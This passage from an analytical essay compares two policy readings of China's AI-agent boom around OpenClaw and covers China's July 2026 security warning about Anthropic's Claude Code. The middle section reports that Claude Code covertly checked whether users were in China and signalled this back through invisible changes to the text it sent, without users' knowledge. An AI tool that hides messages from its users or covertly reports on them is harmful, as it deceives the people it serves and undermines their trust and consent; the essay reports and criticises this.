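ASPI and the Council disagree most sharply about the warnings. Ryan sees the notices from MIIT and CNCERT as signs of a government struggling to catch up. The Council lists many of the same notices, plus the Agent Opinions of May, as evidence that Chinese institutions can respond to a risk while adoption continues. Either account fits the facts, since officials acted within weeks but left most private users without a binding rule on agents.

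Fast adoption can harm users while helping companies. The consultant in Shanghai lost his clients' reports, but Tencent still learned how people use QClaw. The two readings conflict over what another government should do. If Ryan is right that competition weakens guardrails, an American effort to close the deployment gap could weaken them in the United States too. The Council, by contrast, assumes that companies can compete on safety.

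That could work if customers could reliably tell a safe agent from an unsafe one. The Council's proposed independent evaluation is meant to help them do this, which makes it more important to the argument than faster adoption. Without it, American firms would have the same reason as Tencent to work on easy setup first.

### China's warning about Claude Code

In July 2026, China's regulators turned their attention to Claude Code, a tool for programmers from the American company Anthropic. Like OpenClaw, it is an agent that can read files and run commands. Anthropic doesn't offer it in China, partly because of national security concerns, but many Chinese developers get access using foreign phone numbers and payment cards.

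Around the end of June, a Reddit user found that Claude Code had been secretly checking whether people were in China or connected to a Chinese AI lab. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* explains that the program looked at the computer's settings and internet connection, then reported the result to Anthropic by making tiny changes, invisible to users, in the text it sent. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said the check was an experiment aimed at stopping unauthorised resellers and distillation (training one model on another's output), and that Anthropic was removing the code.

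Alibaba responded first. On 2 July it told staff that they could not use Claude Code at work from 10 July, citing "back-door risks", according to *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026). A month earlier, Anthropic had accused Alibaba of trying to copy Claude. Alibaba owns the *South China Morning Post*, which published Shen's story.

On 8 July, MIIT's vulnerability database (NVDB), which had issued the first OpenClaw warning, said Claude Code posed "a severe threat". CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) reports NVDB's claim that the program could send locations and identifying details to Anthropic without consent. NVDB advised users to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to one without the alleged backdoor code.

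According to Chow (2026), in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*, Anthropic replied that people in China were never supposed to be using Claude Code. That is a fair point about its terms of service, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company can refuse to serve a country without hiding the check from its users.

NVDB's warning therefore had a sound factual basis, since Anthropic had already confirmed the hidden code. But "backdoor" was an exaggeration, because the word usually means a concealed way into a system, and the published findings describe signals going out. The Reddit user correctly argued that a program with so much access could be abused to steal files, but he had not found it doing so. The option to upgrade is normal in a security notice, and would be odd if the only aim were to drive out an American product.

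The warning nevertheless became part of a wider dispute. *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026) discussed it alongside the House investigation of American firms that use Chinese models, which was in the news the same week. The House committees had opened their investigation in April, so neither government was simply responding to the other. When the committees later asked DoorDash for documents, Chinese experts called the request politically driven in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Each side had found a real weakness in the other's technology and had commercial reasons to publicise it.

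This makes security advice less useful to the people it should protect. NVDB's February notice about OpenClaw concerned weak settings that anyone could check, but its notice about Claude Code concerned a foreign developer's conduct. A Chinese programmer might reasonably wonder whether NVDB would be as blunt about a Chinese product such as QClaw. An American reading a federal advisory on Kimi Claw could likewise wonder whether the government would be as blunt about Claude Code.

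The affair also hurts the Council's proposal, because American companies can hardly win customers abroad on trust if they hide code that sorts users by location. The IAPS memo on Kimi Claw lacks a documented case of an agent secretly sending information about its users to the company behind it. Claude Code provides one, though the company was American and the information was much narrower than the contents of an inbox.

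### After the craze

According to Capelouto, Chinese interest in OpenClaw had collapsed by September, and the United States had more instances than China. This weakens the Council's argument the most, because the argument opened with China's lead in instances in March. Capelouto also mentions analysts who thought the craze had made the Chinese public seem more excited about AI than it was, although optimism about the technology remains higher there.

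American companies had also found a way to get many people using agents. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, passed 5 million weekly users in June, and that Sam Altman put its active users at 20 million in August. Those figures are worldwide, but far larger than any count of OpenClaw instances. In the spring, the Council had described the United States as still looking for its own "deployment engine".

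The Council's points about platforms and prices still hold, and Thorbecke's forecast has held up fairly well. The office agents that drew Chinese users away from OpenClaw can do about 90% of what a general agent does, at a lower price, according to 虎嗅网. Specialised agents for customer service, manufacturing and finance were growing too. So a fall in OpenClaw use doesn't show that Chinese people stopped using agents.

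The decline matters to Ryan's argument in two ways. Fewer people now run an unprotected copy at home, and they were the hardest group to protect. High bills and difficult software probably did more to cause this decline than any regulator. Those who switched to WorkBuddy or ArkClaw now use an agent provided by a Chinese company, and Beijing can order that company to change its settings, though it still hasn't.

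The decline in OpenClaw use barely weakens IAPS's argument, which doesn't depend on how many people in China ran it. If anything, the decline supports the argument, because 虎嗅网 names Kimi Claw among the hosted products that drew users away from OpenClaw. IAPS still needs a count of Kimi Claw's users outside China, and nobody has published one.
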